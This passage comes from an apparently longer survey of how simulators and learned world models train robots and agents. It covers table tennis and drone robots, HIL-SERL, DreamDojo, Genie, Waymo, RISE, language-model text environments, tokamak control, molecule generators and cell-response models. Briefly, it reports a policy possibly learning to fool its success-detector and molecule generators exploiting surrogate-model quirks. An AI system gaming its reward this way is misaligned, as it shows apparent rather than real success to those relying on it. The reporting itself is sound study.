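Swift beat champion drone racers three years before the Ace paper appeared. AIhub calls Ace the first robot to beat elite players in a competitive physical sport, which is true only if drone racing doesn't count as one.

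The evidence that Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot, can beat professionals comes from the company. Ace won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. *What Happened After the Nature Paper*, a June 2026 Sony AI blog post, reports matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace beat seven of them at least once, including Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano, who were 26th and 31st in the women's world rankings.

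Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without external umpires. In the other four, Ace won every match against Kihara and Hirano, half of its matches against one man and a third of those against another. Across all the sessions, it won at least 75% of its matches against each woman, and anywhere from none to all of its matches against each of the four men. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because stronger serves and more power could get past its defence. The company describes seven of Ace's opponents as ranked professionals, but three of them no longer had a world ranking.

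These results probably show a large improvement, since the scores are public and the opponents are named, but they don't show that Ace is superhuman. Most of the players were also facing it for the first time, and a person who played it often might find weaknesses.

### Fast reactions or learned skill?

Ace reacts in 20.2 milliseconds, about eleven times as fast as its opponents, who take 230. Without air resistance, a ball hit at 20 metres a second would travel 40 centimetres in Ace's reaction time and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, in a person's. People therefore have to start moving before they can see where a fast ball is going, using the opponent's body and racket as clues, while Ace can wait to see the ball's flight. Ace also measures the ball's spin, which a person has to infer.

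But fast reactions were not enough. Ace already had this advantage in April 2025, when it lost to both professionals. By the following spring, Sony AI had reduced the ball-detection time only slightly, from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. It had also trained larger networks on shots by stronger players, corrected the simulated physics, and added a reward for moving into position early. New motors and lighter parts let the arm accelerate faster. Because these changes were made together, the results can't show how much of the improvement was due to learning.

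Swift's advantage was smaller. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration, which pilots on the ground can't feel. But its camera took 30 images a second, while theirs took 120. Swift left the podium an average of 0.12 seconds before the pilots, about a quarter of the half-second gap between its fastest race and theirs. It gained much of the rest in sharp turns, where it flew tighter lines. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it had learned to plan further ahead than the pilots, who plan about one gate ahead, but its quicker reactions may also have let it fly closer to the limit.

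A fairer test would delay each robot's sensor readings until its reactions were as slow as a person's, then retrain it. Ace would probably become much weaker unless it also learned to read its opponent's movements. The test would be less informative about usefulness, however, because there is no reason to slow a factory robot's reactions to a person's speed.

### Learning on the robot itself

Some engineers avoid the reality gap by training on the physical robot. With DayDreamer, described in section 4, a robot learned to walk this way in an hour with the help of a world model. HIL-SERL, a model-free system, instead relies on frequent help from a person. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used it to teach one or two robot arms tasks such as plugging memory into a motherboard and fitting a car dashboard.

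An operator first steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A small network learns from these to recognise when the task is complete, and its output serves as the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practises on its own, and the operator takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck, which happens less often as the policy improves. The learning algorithm draws half of its data from the demonstrations and corrections and half from the robot's own practice.

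The table compares some of the results with those of a policy that only imitated people, using the same amount of human data.

| Task | Practice (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Plugging in a loose USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 and 6.7 |
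| Fitting a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 and 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not given |

Luo and colleagues call the speeds superhuman, but they compare them with the imitating policy's times. A person fitting the parts by hand might well be faster.

Six hours of practice is far less than the 13,000 years used to train the Rubik's Cube hand. The tasks are different, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, but several features of HIL-SERL clearly reduce the practice it needs. Most attempts last only a few seconds. Demonstrations show the robot how to succeed, which solves the exploration problem that so many agents failed to solve in Montezuma's Revenge. The network that processes the camera images was also already trained on a large collection of photographs.

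The main drawback is the human time required. Someone has to watch the robot, correct it, and, for some tasks, put the parts back after each attempt. Each new task also needs its own demonstrations and practice. The reward can also be wrong. The network that recognises success is usually over 95% accurate, but a policy could learn to produce images that fool it, so the researchers add training examples when they find such errors.

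By 2026, others had taken up the approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tested a variant on five tasks with a different robot arm, starting with 20 demonstrations, and compared it with HIL-SERL, among other methods. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several systems that use human corrections and reinforcement learning to improve vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It criticises this line of work for using reinforcement learning for the whole task, including the easy approach to an object, and for giving too little attention to changes in what the cameras see.

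### Which physics, horizons and contacts carry over?

The amount of real data each system needed depends largely on how much of its physics the engineers could already write down.

| System | Data from the real world | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | Under 4 minutes of motor recordings | Feet on the ground | 25% faster than its previous record |
| Rubik's Cube hand | Measurements to calibrate the simulator | Fingers on a cube with moving parts | 2 of 10 full sequences |
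| Swift | About 50 seconds of flight | None | 15 of 25 races won |
| Ace in April 2025 | Recorded play and ball measurements | Brief impacts with the ball | 3 of 5 matches won against elite players, 0 of 2 against professionals |
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 6 hours of practice per task | Tight fits, cables and a belt | 100% success |

Rigid limbs, flying drones and bouncing balls follow equations with fairly few unknowns. A few seconds or minutes of data can correct for what those equations leave out, such as a motor's delay or drag at high speed. Brief or simple contact is manageable to simulate, but contact is much harder to simulate when several fingers keep hold of an object whose parts also move, because a small error in friction can determine whether a piece turns or slips.

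Soft and flexible objects are harder still. In the Jenga task, a whip bends at high speed and pushes against the air before it strikes a block. Luo and colleagues call these dynamics intractably complex, yet the robot learned the task in 75 minutes of practice. But none of these experiments compared both routes on the same task, so the division may partly reflect which tasks each group chose.

The horizon matters because a longer task can require more actions to succeed in a row. If every move of the Rubik's Cube sequence were equally likely to succeed, finishing 20% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per move, and finishing 90% of the time would require about 99.8%. ANYmal, however, can correct a poor step with the next one, and Ace loses one point for a mistake before play starts again. Frequent feedback keeps small simulation errors from building up, but it doesn't help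 once the hand has dropped the cube.

A simulator that has worked well can become inadequate as the policy improves. As its table tennis robot Ace met stronger opponents and hit harder, Sony AI discovered that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast balls. Smashes that landed on the table in the simulator flew too far in reality. Nobody had checked the simulator at those speeds, and the matches then supplied the data to correct it.

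## Can world models trained on video and text replace hand-built simulators?

Swift's engineers had equations for flight, and Ace's had equations for a spinning ball. Nobody has good equations for how a backpack behaves when a robot stuffs clothes into it, but there is plenty of video of people packing bags. Text also describes many situations that nobody has programmed into a simulator. A world model trained on enough video or text might therefore let agents practice tasks that have no simulator.

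A world model trained on video and text has three possible uses. It can generate test cases for an existing policy, where even an imperfect scene may reveal a weakness. It can compare policies, as long as it ranks them correctly. The most demanding use is training a policy that then works in reality, because training also rewards the policy for exploiting the model's errors. Success at one use is weak evidence that the model will succeed at the others.

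### Adding actions to video

Video shows a model what usually happens next, but an agent needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. Most recordings of robots show skilled operators succeeding. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026) reports that models trained on these recordings often fail to respond to unusual actions. Such a model might show a robot lifting a cup that its hand has missed.

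Video of people is more plentiful and varied, but it rarely includes a record of their exact movements. DreamDojo, a world model from Nvidia, fills in the missing actions. One network compares each frame with the next and compresses what changed into 32 numbers, which Gao and colleagues call a latent action. Another network has to redraw the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Because 32 numbers can't describe a whole picture, they mainly describe the movement.

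The main model, which could already generate general video, then trains on 44,711 hours of first-person video, learning to predict later frames from earlier ones and latent actions. To adapt it to a particular robot, the researchers replace the layer that takes in the latent actions with a new one for the robot's motor commands, then retrain the whole model on recordings of that robot.

In a test with objects that didn't appear in the robot's recordings, pretraining with latent actions reduced the squared error in the predicted pixels by roughly 9%, and pretraining with hand movements measured by a headset reduced it by roughly 11%. Pretraining on the same video without actions gave no improvement in this test but helped a little in a second one.

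Twelve volunteers also compared generated videos of unfamiliar scenes. In about 73% of comparisons, they preferred videos from the larger of two DreamDojo models to those from the video model it started from, both for physical realism and for following the robot's actions. But viewers can't judge everything that affects a policy's success. For example, a two-millimetre gap between a finger and a cup is hard to see, but it determines whether the robot lifts the cup.

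Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, calls DreamDojo "Simulation 2.0", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. Nvidia lists its uses as remote control of a robot inside the model, planning, and policy evaluation. Gao and colleagues use it to evaluate policies for a robot that packs fruit.

### Genie and the Waymo World Model

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene a user can move through (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It generates 24 frames a second, and the company says scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. Project Genie, the version for subscribers, at first ended each scene after 60 seconds.

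DeepMind also used Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds. The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) reports that SIMA reached particular objects in generated warehouses. SIMA did this inside the model, so the result doesn't show how a robot would do in a real warehouse.

Google previewed the successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 and opened it to subscribers on 18 November. Users can now change the scene in words while it runs, and the company claims more realistic collisions and airflow. Sources differ on how long a scene lasts. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of a few minutes, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports two minutes. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) gives about one minute of continuous control, compared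 with the three minutes Genie 3 now allows.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects in Genie 4 drift over time, that several independent agents are hard to model together, and that the model can't reproduce real places exactly. In the company's robotics demonstration, a language model breaks a task into written steps, and Genie 4 generates video of a robot carrying them out. One example shows the humanoid robot Apollo playing draughts. The company calls this an "infinite playground" for robotics. But a policy that controls an arm has to learn the result of each motor command, and a caption such as "move the red piece" doesn't specify those commands.

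In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, introduced the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 adapted to driving. It generates camera images and lidar, which are laser measurements of distance. Waymo says most driving models learn only from their companies' own road data. Genie 3 learned from much more varied video, so Waymo's model can generate scenes its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant.

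Engineers can also simulate a route the car didn't take. Simulations that only reconstruct a recorded drive fail when the new route is too different, because the cameras didn't record everything the car would see on it. The world model generates the missing parts. However, if engineers want to test whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first, the model also has to predict how the other driver would have reacted, and they can't check that prediction against the recording.

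Waymo presents the model as a tool for testing and preparation. Its announcement includes many examples but no measurement of how well results in generated scenes predict results on the road. The lack of such a measurement is less of a problem for test cases than for the other uses. If the software drives into a generated flood, engineers can examine the mistake and decide whether it would matter in reality. If the software passes a test, the result is harder to interpret, because a generated elephant, for example, may not behave like a real one.

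### RISE: practice in a video model, tests on a robot

The strongest evidence for training policies inside a video model comes from *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which improved a policy this way and then tested it on a physical two-armed robot. The robot had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack clothes into a backpack and zip it, and close a box around a cup.

The policy starts as a vision-language-action model called π0.5. For each task, it first learns from demonstrations, recorded attempts and human corrections. Imagined practice then begins from a recorded moment. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements, and the world model predicts what the robot's cameras would show. A second network, $\mathcal V$, estimates how far the task has progressed in each predicted view $\hat o$. The sequence's score is the average predicted progress minus the progress at the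 start:

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathcal V(\hat o_{t+k}) - \mathcal V(o_t)$$

Here $H$ is the number of movements in the sequence. As an invented example, suppose the progress estimate starts at 0.40. If it averages 0.46 over the predicted views, the score is 0.06. If the robot drops a brick and the average falls to 0.35, the score is −0.05. The policy learns which movements go with which scores. On the real robot, it then generates movements that go with the highest score.

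Practice restarts from another recorded moment after at most two sequences, which limits the build-up of errors. The model also never has to simulate a whole task and assess whether it succeeded, so it avoids the false successes that *WoVR* describes in section 5.

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the physical robot. RECAP learns from the same recordings as RISE but without imagined practice.

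| Method | Sorting bricks | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, imitation only | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| π0.5 with PPO | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| RECAP | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| RISE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per task. Small differences could therefore be due to chance, but RISE leads RECAP by at least 35 percentage points on every task.

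Yang and colleagues ran another experiment on the bricks to test where the gain came from. The policy succeeded in 35% of attempts without imagined practice, in 40% when it tried new movements only from recorded scenes, and in 70% when it could also continue from imagined ones. When they did not pretrain the world model on large robot datasets, success fell to 15%.

Training still required real recordings throughout. When they made up 10% of the training data in the practice stage, the policy succeeded in 5% of attempts. The success rate rose to 50% when they made up 60% of the data, and fell to 30% when they made up 90%. Yang and colleagues think the policy forgets what it learned when it has too few recordings and stays too close to its old behaviour when it has too many, which is the same trade-off as in section 6.

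RISE is evidence that a learned model can replace a simulator on tasks with soft objects and difficult contact, but not that it can produce superhuman skill. Each task needed its own recordings and about three days of further world-model training on eight H100 chips. HIL-SERL, from section 7, needed only a few hours of real practice per task, though its tasks were different. Yang and colleagues warn that their model can predict impossible events in rare situations.

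### Language models as text environments

An agent that uses a website or plays a text game alternates between reading and acting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, an October 2026 overview, explains that a language model trained to continue records of such interactions can learn a policy by predicting the agent's next action and a world model by predicting the website's or game's next response.

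*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tested the second possibility in five text environments. The researchers trained two fairly small language models on records of GPT-4o at work, with 40,000 records for each of three environments and 70,000 for a mock shopping site. Seven agents then attempted tasks inside the world model, and the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real environment to see whether they still worked.

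The table gives the results for one of the two world models, built on Qwen2.5-7B. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real response exactly. The success rates are percentages averaged over the seven agents, and the transfer ratio is the replayed rate divided by the real one.

| Environment | Correct predictions | Success in the real environment | Success in the world model | Success when replayed | Transfer ratio |
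|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 99.9% | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| School science (SciWorld) | 98.6% | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 70.6% | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| Shopping site (WebShop) | 79.1% | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

In the fifth environment, where agents call software tools, only 48.9% of predictions were correct. This environment has no transfer ratio because each task has one exchange.

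Accuracy per step predicts transfer poorly. Exact matching understates accuracy in the text adventures, because different wording can describe the same situation. On the shopping site, a model that predicts 79% of responses correctly would get five in a row right only 31% of the time if its errors were independent. Many errors evidently don't matter, such as a wrong detail about a product the agent never buys.

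The shopping results also varied widely between agents, with a transfer ratio of 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini. The second world model, built on Llama, did somewhat better, averaging 0.76. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* gives the overall figure as around 70%.

The main difficulty is that the model has to make up the results of each search, and general knowledge doesn't include what a particular shop has in stock. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

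These figures also show how well the world model ranks agents. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven agents, it orders 20 correctly for household tasks, 19 for shopping and 16 for science. The shopping model underestimates every agent's performance but mostly keeps them in order. The science model's estimates are closer on average, but it places Claude Sonnet 4.5 below GPT-4-turbo, which does far worse in the real environment. None of these agents had trained inside the model, so the ranking was not tested on agents that had learned to exploit the model's errors.

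Agents also used the world model to check a purchase before making it, since buying the wrong item ends the task. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. Allowing more checks often helped less, and with up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was 25.6%.

Li and colleagues trained a new agent to imitate 1,000 successful runs generated in the world model. In the science environment, it did as well as an agent trained on 1,000 real runs, and the results for shopping were similar. In another experiment, agents that first learned to predict the environment's responses did better after reinforcement learning. Both results are encouraging, but neither experiment tests a policy optimised for reward inside the model over a long period.

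All five environments are already available as software, so a learned copy of them saves little. A language model would be more useful for simulating live websites and other settings that nobody can reset or copy. Transfer was worst on the shopping site, which resembles those settings most closely.

### Does a simulator need data about failures first?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that simulation can replace slow experience in the real world. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he accepts that a simulator only has to be close enough to reality for skills to transfer, but argues that it is hard to know what to leave out.

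Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers must decide whether details such as fuel sloshing in a tank matter. They learn this largely from rockets that fail. Engineers who know about sloshing can guard against it in the real rocket, and those who don't will probably leave it out of the simulator. Lee concludes that a realistic simulation often requires gathering real data first, so practice in simulation can't replace that step.

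Lee's main example is Waymo, but his description of it is out of date. The essay probably dates from the winter of 2023–24, since he mentions a recent "November piece" and writes that Waymo's driverless service doesn't yet use freeways. He argued that 20 billion simulated miles had not made Waymo's cars superhuman. He noted that they already crashed less often than the average driver, but that unusual traffic or a police officer's directions could still confuse them.

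Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports over 500,000 paid rides a week. By Waymo's own figures, its cars drove 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, about 3 instead of an expected 58.

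An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the general picture over a smaller distance, about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to police, Waymo had 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

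This record is much stronger than the one Lee described, but it doesn't meet section 1's standard for "superhuman". The human figures include tired, drunk and distracted drivers, not just the best. Critics quoted by Infobae add that ordinary traffic includes old cars, so automatic emergency braking may explain part of the gap. Waymo's own comparison covers only city streets, and the company hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths on their own.

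Waymo's record doesn't refute Lee's argument either. Waymo had driven 20 million real miles by 2021, and Lee credits its real driving data for the quality of its simulator. Waymo hasn't shown how much of its safety record is due to simulation, so we can't infer from its success whether simulated miles replace real ones.

The Waymo World Model does weaken one part of the argument, because data about a rare event can come from other people's recordings. A Waymo car doesn't have to encounter a tornado if Genie 3 has learned from video of tornadoes. But this works only for dangers that somebody has filmed, and Lee is most concerned about failures that nobody has thought of yet.

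Failures also matter in the newer experiments. RISE learned its progress estimates partly through a method that uses failed attempts, and without that method, success on the bricks fell from 70% to 35%. Li and colleagues found something similar with text. When a science model learned from 4,000 of GPT-4o's records, the transfer ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49, compared with 0.81 when the same number of records came from four different agents. Records of one strong agent contain too few of the mistakes that weaker agents make.

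Lee's requirement for real data can be modest where good equations exist, as with Swift, which used 50 seconds of real flight. A learned model can start from general video instead of equations, but how much real data it then needs probably depends on how closely that video resembles the task.

### Rebuilding real scenes in a conventional simulator

Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, also wants to start from real data, but he would use it to build a conventional simulator. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he expects robots to develop as language models did, which first imitated human text and then improved through reinforcement learning. Imitation rewards guessing confidently over admitting ignorance, because the guess usually looks more like the right answer. Reinforcement learning scores the final result, so it penalises wrong guesses.

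Robots trained by imitation have a similar reliability problem, and Vedder thinks people can't keep correcting them by hand on every new task, so the robots need reinforcement learning too. This argument supports learned and conventional simulators equally, but Vedder also predicts, with a "high degree of confidence", that the best approach will be to rebuild real scenes in a conventional simulator, train there, and transfer the policy back to the real world.

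World Labs, a company co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, has a similar programme. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes recording a real task, rebuilding it as a simulation, and varying the objects, lighting, physics and camera positions thousands of times. The company claims that the resulting policies learn complex tasks with no real training data and run for hours on physical robots, and that tests in its simulations predict which policies will do better in reality. If so, the simulations could be used both to train policies and to rank them, but these are the company's own early results, not an independent test.

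The claim of "no real training data" also needs a qualification, because World Labs builds the simulation from measurements of the real robot and objects and from demonstrations of the task, even if the policy then trains entirely in simulation. Lee expects real data to come first in this way.

A conventional simulator can provide the exact resets and automatic scores described in section 1, and its rules stay fixed however long a rollout lasts. RISE instead has to learn its progress estimates, which adds another set of errors for a policy to exploit.

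Conventional simulators are also faster, at least for simple bodies. The simulator for the ANYmal robot ran about a thousand times faster than real time. DreamDojo's fast version generates 10.8 frames a second on an H100, which is roughly real time for a robot that acts ten times a second. At that speed, simulating a million one-minute attempts would take almost two years on one H100, or about 16 hours on a thousand.

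The case for learned models is strongest where the physics is hard to write down, as with RISE's backpack, or where the scenes are too varied to build one by one, as with Waymo's rare events. World Labs says that cables, packaging and tools bend in ways simple models can't fully capture, so it combines scenes generated by world models with robot simulation and varies its techniques by task. Its programme is therefore less purely conventional than the one Vedder recommends.

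## Can the method reach laboratory science?

Laboratory problems differ greatly in how much of an experiment's outcome a computer can predict. The magnetic forces on a plasma follow known equations. Chemists usually rely on measurements of other molecules to guess how strongly a new one will act on a protein. Nobody has equations for everything a cell does after a biologist switches off one of its genes.

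### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, away from the walls. Coils around the vessel control the plasma's shape and position. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better, but it tends to drift up or down until it hits the wall. Engineers usually calculate the coil settings in advance and add several separate controllers to correct them. They have to redo much of this work for each new plasma shape.

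Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with a single policy on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second.

The policy trained entirely in a simulator. The simulator assumes that the magnetic force on the plasma balances its pressure at every moment:

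$$\mathbf{J}\times\mathbf{B} = \nabla p$$

Here $\mathbf{J}$ is the electric current density, $\mathbf{B}$ is the magnetic field, and $\nabla p$ is the change in pressure from place to place. The researchers left out how heat and current spread through the plasma to make the simulator fast enough for training. It was still much slower than a typical game, so they ran 5,000 copies at once, usually for one to three days.

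Several precautions kept the policy from relying on the simulator's errors. During training, the simulator varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile within ranges taken from past experiments, and added realistic delays and sensor noise. When the plasma entered a state the simulator was known to predict badly, the episode ended with a large penalty. MOReL's halt states in section 6 work in much the same way, but MOReL uses an ensemble of networks to identify where the model is unreliable, whereas here physicists identified those states.

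Degrave and colleagues ran the policies on TCV without further training. They considered it reasonable for the plasma's outline to be off by up to 2 centimetres and its current by up to 5 kiloamperes. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

| Plasma | Error in shape (cm) | Error in current (kA) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test: growing, stretching and moving the plasma | 0.75 | 0.62 |
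| Very tall plasma | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| "Negative triangularity", a reversed D shape | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over more of the wall | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The very tall plasma is the hardest to hold steady. At its growth rate of 1.4 kilohertz, a small vertical drift grows about 2.7 times as large in 0.7 milliseconds, or seven steps of the policy. The policy gets new measurements at every step, so it can correct the drift before it becomes large.

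The policy also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, the full length of the planned test. Degrave and colleagues think conventional controllers could probably do this too, but only after much design work. To train their policy for it, they had to change the starting state and the reward, and they used a simpler version of the simulator.

No person could adjust 19 coils by hand at that speed, so "superhuman" doesn't mean much here. The natural comparison is with conventional controllers, and the main advantage that Degrave and colleagues claim over them is less engineering work for each new shape.

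They also explain why they didn't learn from TCV's records of past experiments. Few or no records exist for an unfamiliar plasma shape, and collecting them would require a controller that could already produce that shape. Physical equations, however, can predict how a plasma will behave in a shape nobody has made.

### Tokamaks since 2022

Other groups have taken up the approach. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists work on magnetic control for four more tokamaks (DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U), though some of the work it reviews took place only in simulation. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to avoid instabilities on DIII-D and to plan safe plasma shutdowns on TCV.

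Adishchev and colleagues, who work at a fusion company, take on a longer task, controlling a small plasma in EAST for the first 1.2 seconds after it forms. The policy must raise the current and density, enlarge the plasma, and detach it from the inner wall. It receives the desired values as inputs, so one policy can serve many experimental plans.

Detaching the plasma from the wall is partly an exploration problem, like reaching the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge. A policy can earn a decent reward by leaving the plasma against the wall, and it has to control the plasma for a few hundred steps before detaching it. The researchers therefore added a bonus for every step after the plasma has detached.

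The policy detached the plasma in 86% of 1,024 simulated tests and kept it detached until the end in 58%. Failures were most common at high currents, some of which may be impossible to reach without extra heating. The policy hasn't run on the real machine, so these results don't show whether it would transfer as Degrave and colleagues' policies did.

### High scores for molecules nobody has made

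In drug design, a program can propose far more molecules than chemists can make, so a surrogate model scores them. A surrogate model is a fast learned predictor that stands in for a slow experiment or calculation. This one learns from molecules that chemists have already tested and estimates the probability that a new one will act on a particular protein. A generator then searches for molecules with high scores. If the generator is a reinforcement learner, its actions build a molecule piece by piece and the surrogate's score is the reward.

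The generator can raise this score without finding a better molecule, because of the optimizer's curse described in section 5. In an invented example, it compares 10,000 molecules that each have a 30% chance of being active, using surrogate estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average nearly 69%, even though that molecule is no better than the rest.

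Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, devised a way to detect the problem. They split a set of tested molecules in two and trained three models:

- The optimisation model learns from the first half, and its score guides the generator.
- The model control learns from the same half but trains separately. If it gives the new molecules lower scores, the generator has exploited quirks of one particular trained model.
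- The data control learns from the second half. If its scores are lower still, the generator has also exploited quirks of the first half's data.

In the invented example, a control model would give the winning molecule about 30% if its errors were uncorrelated with the surrogate's, and about 49% if the correlation were 0.5.

In the experiments, the optimisation score rose to high values while the control scores lagged behind, and some fell as the search went on. This can happen without reinforcement learning. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* repeated the experiments for three proteins with three generators: one evolves molecules by mutation, one writes them as text with a neural network, and one searches a learned map of possible molecules.

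That paper attributes the problem to the predictive models rather than the generators. An earlier version reports that, with suitable predictive models, the generated molecules also score well on the controls. But all three scores are predictions, and the models that make them can share an error, as in the refugee example in section 5. A control score is therefore a useful warning when it is low, but it can't show that a molecule works.

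In materials research, the surrogate often replaces a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, which is itself an approximation. Researchers can check the surrogate by running the full calculation on the best candidates, but they can check the calculation only by making the material and measuring it.

### Can a model predict what a cell will do?

Biologists can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A model that predicted these changes could serve as a simulator for choosing treatments. Several research groups have trained large neural networks, called foundation models, on measurements from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting these changes.

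In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. The first task used cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

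The simplest serious competitor adds the effects of the two genes. If $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the measurements after changing gene A or gene B alone, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the measurement in untreated cells, it predicts

$$\hat y = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

Suppose a third gene has an activity of 5 in untreated cells, 6 after changing gene A and 7 after changing gene B, on a logarithmic scale. The predicted activity after changing both is $6 + 7 - 5 = 8$. Every deep model had substantially larger errors than this rule, which needs no data on pairs.

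The additive rule can't predict interactions, where two genes together have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are often what biologists most want to find. The deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The researchers had asked the models' developers to check the test code, so a simple mistake in running the models is less likely.

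In another task, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that experimenters had not changed in the training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even the average result over all the training experiments. The best method was a linear model that had learned from gene changes in a different type of cell. Learning from unaltered cells helped only a little. As with DreamDojo's videos in section 8, the data were more useful when they recorded actions, in this case gene changes.

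For most genes, three of the foundation models gave almost the same prediction whichever gene the experimenters had changed. Such predictions can have a small average error, because most genes hardly respond to most changes. But they are of little use to an agent choosing which gene to change. The VizDoom model in section 5 had the same problem when nearly every policy survived in it.

### The dispute over measurements

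*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, the main reply to these findings, argues that the poor results come largely from how the benchmarks measure success.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent comparisons, supports part of this argument. It tested 13 models on 25 datasets with 24 measures. For most datasets, predicted and measured gene activity correlated above 0.95. However, these correlations were highest when the treatment had little effect, and a model can then score well by predicting the gene activity of untreated cells. When scored on changes from untreated cells instead, the models did better on treatments with large effects.

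The PerturbNet model was best at identifying which genes would change, both for unfamiliar single genes and for pairs. The foundation models still made predictions that were too similar to one another, and they underestimated the effect when two genes reinforce each other. No method consistently predicted how a new type of cell would respond.

Other 2026 results are also discouraging. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* tested four models, some of them newer, and found only a modest correlation between predicted and measured changes. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four datasets, though the task was predicting how a new group of cells would respond to a familiar treatment. The review *Representation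 learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as still open and recommends choosing measures that suit the intended use.

Reinforcement learning is meant to use the model to choose actions, so the most relevant test is one in which researchers would use each model to choose a few gene changes to achieve a stated effect, make those changes in real cells, and compare the results with those of simple methods. High accuracy on recorded experiments can't replace this test, for the reasons given in section 5.

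### Using the experiment itself

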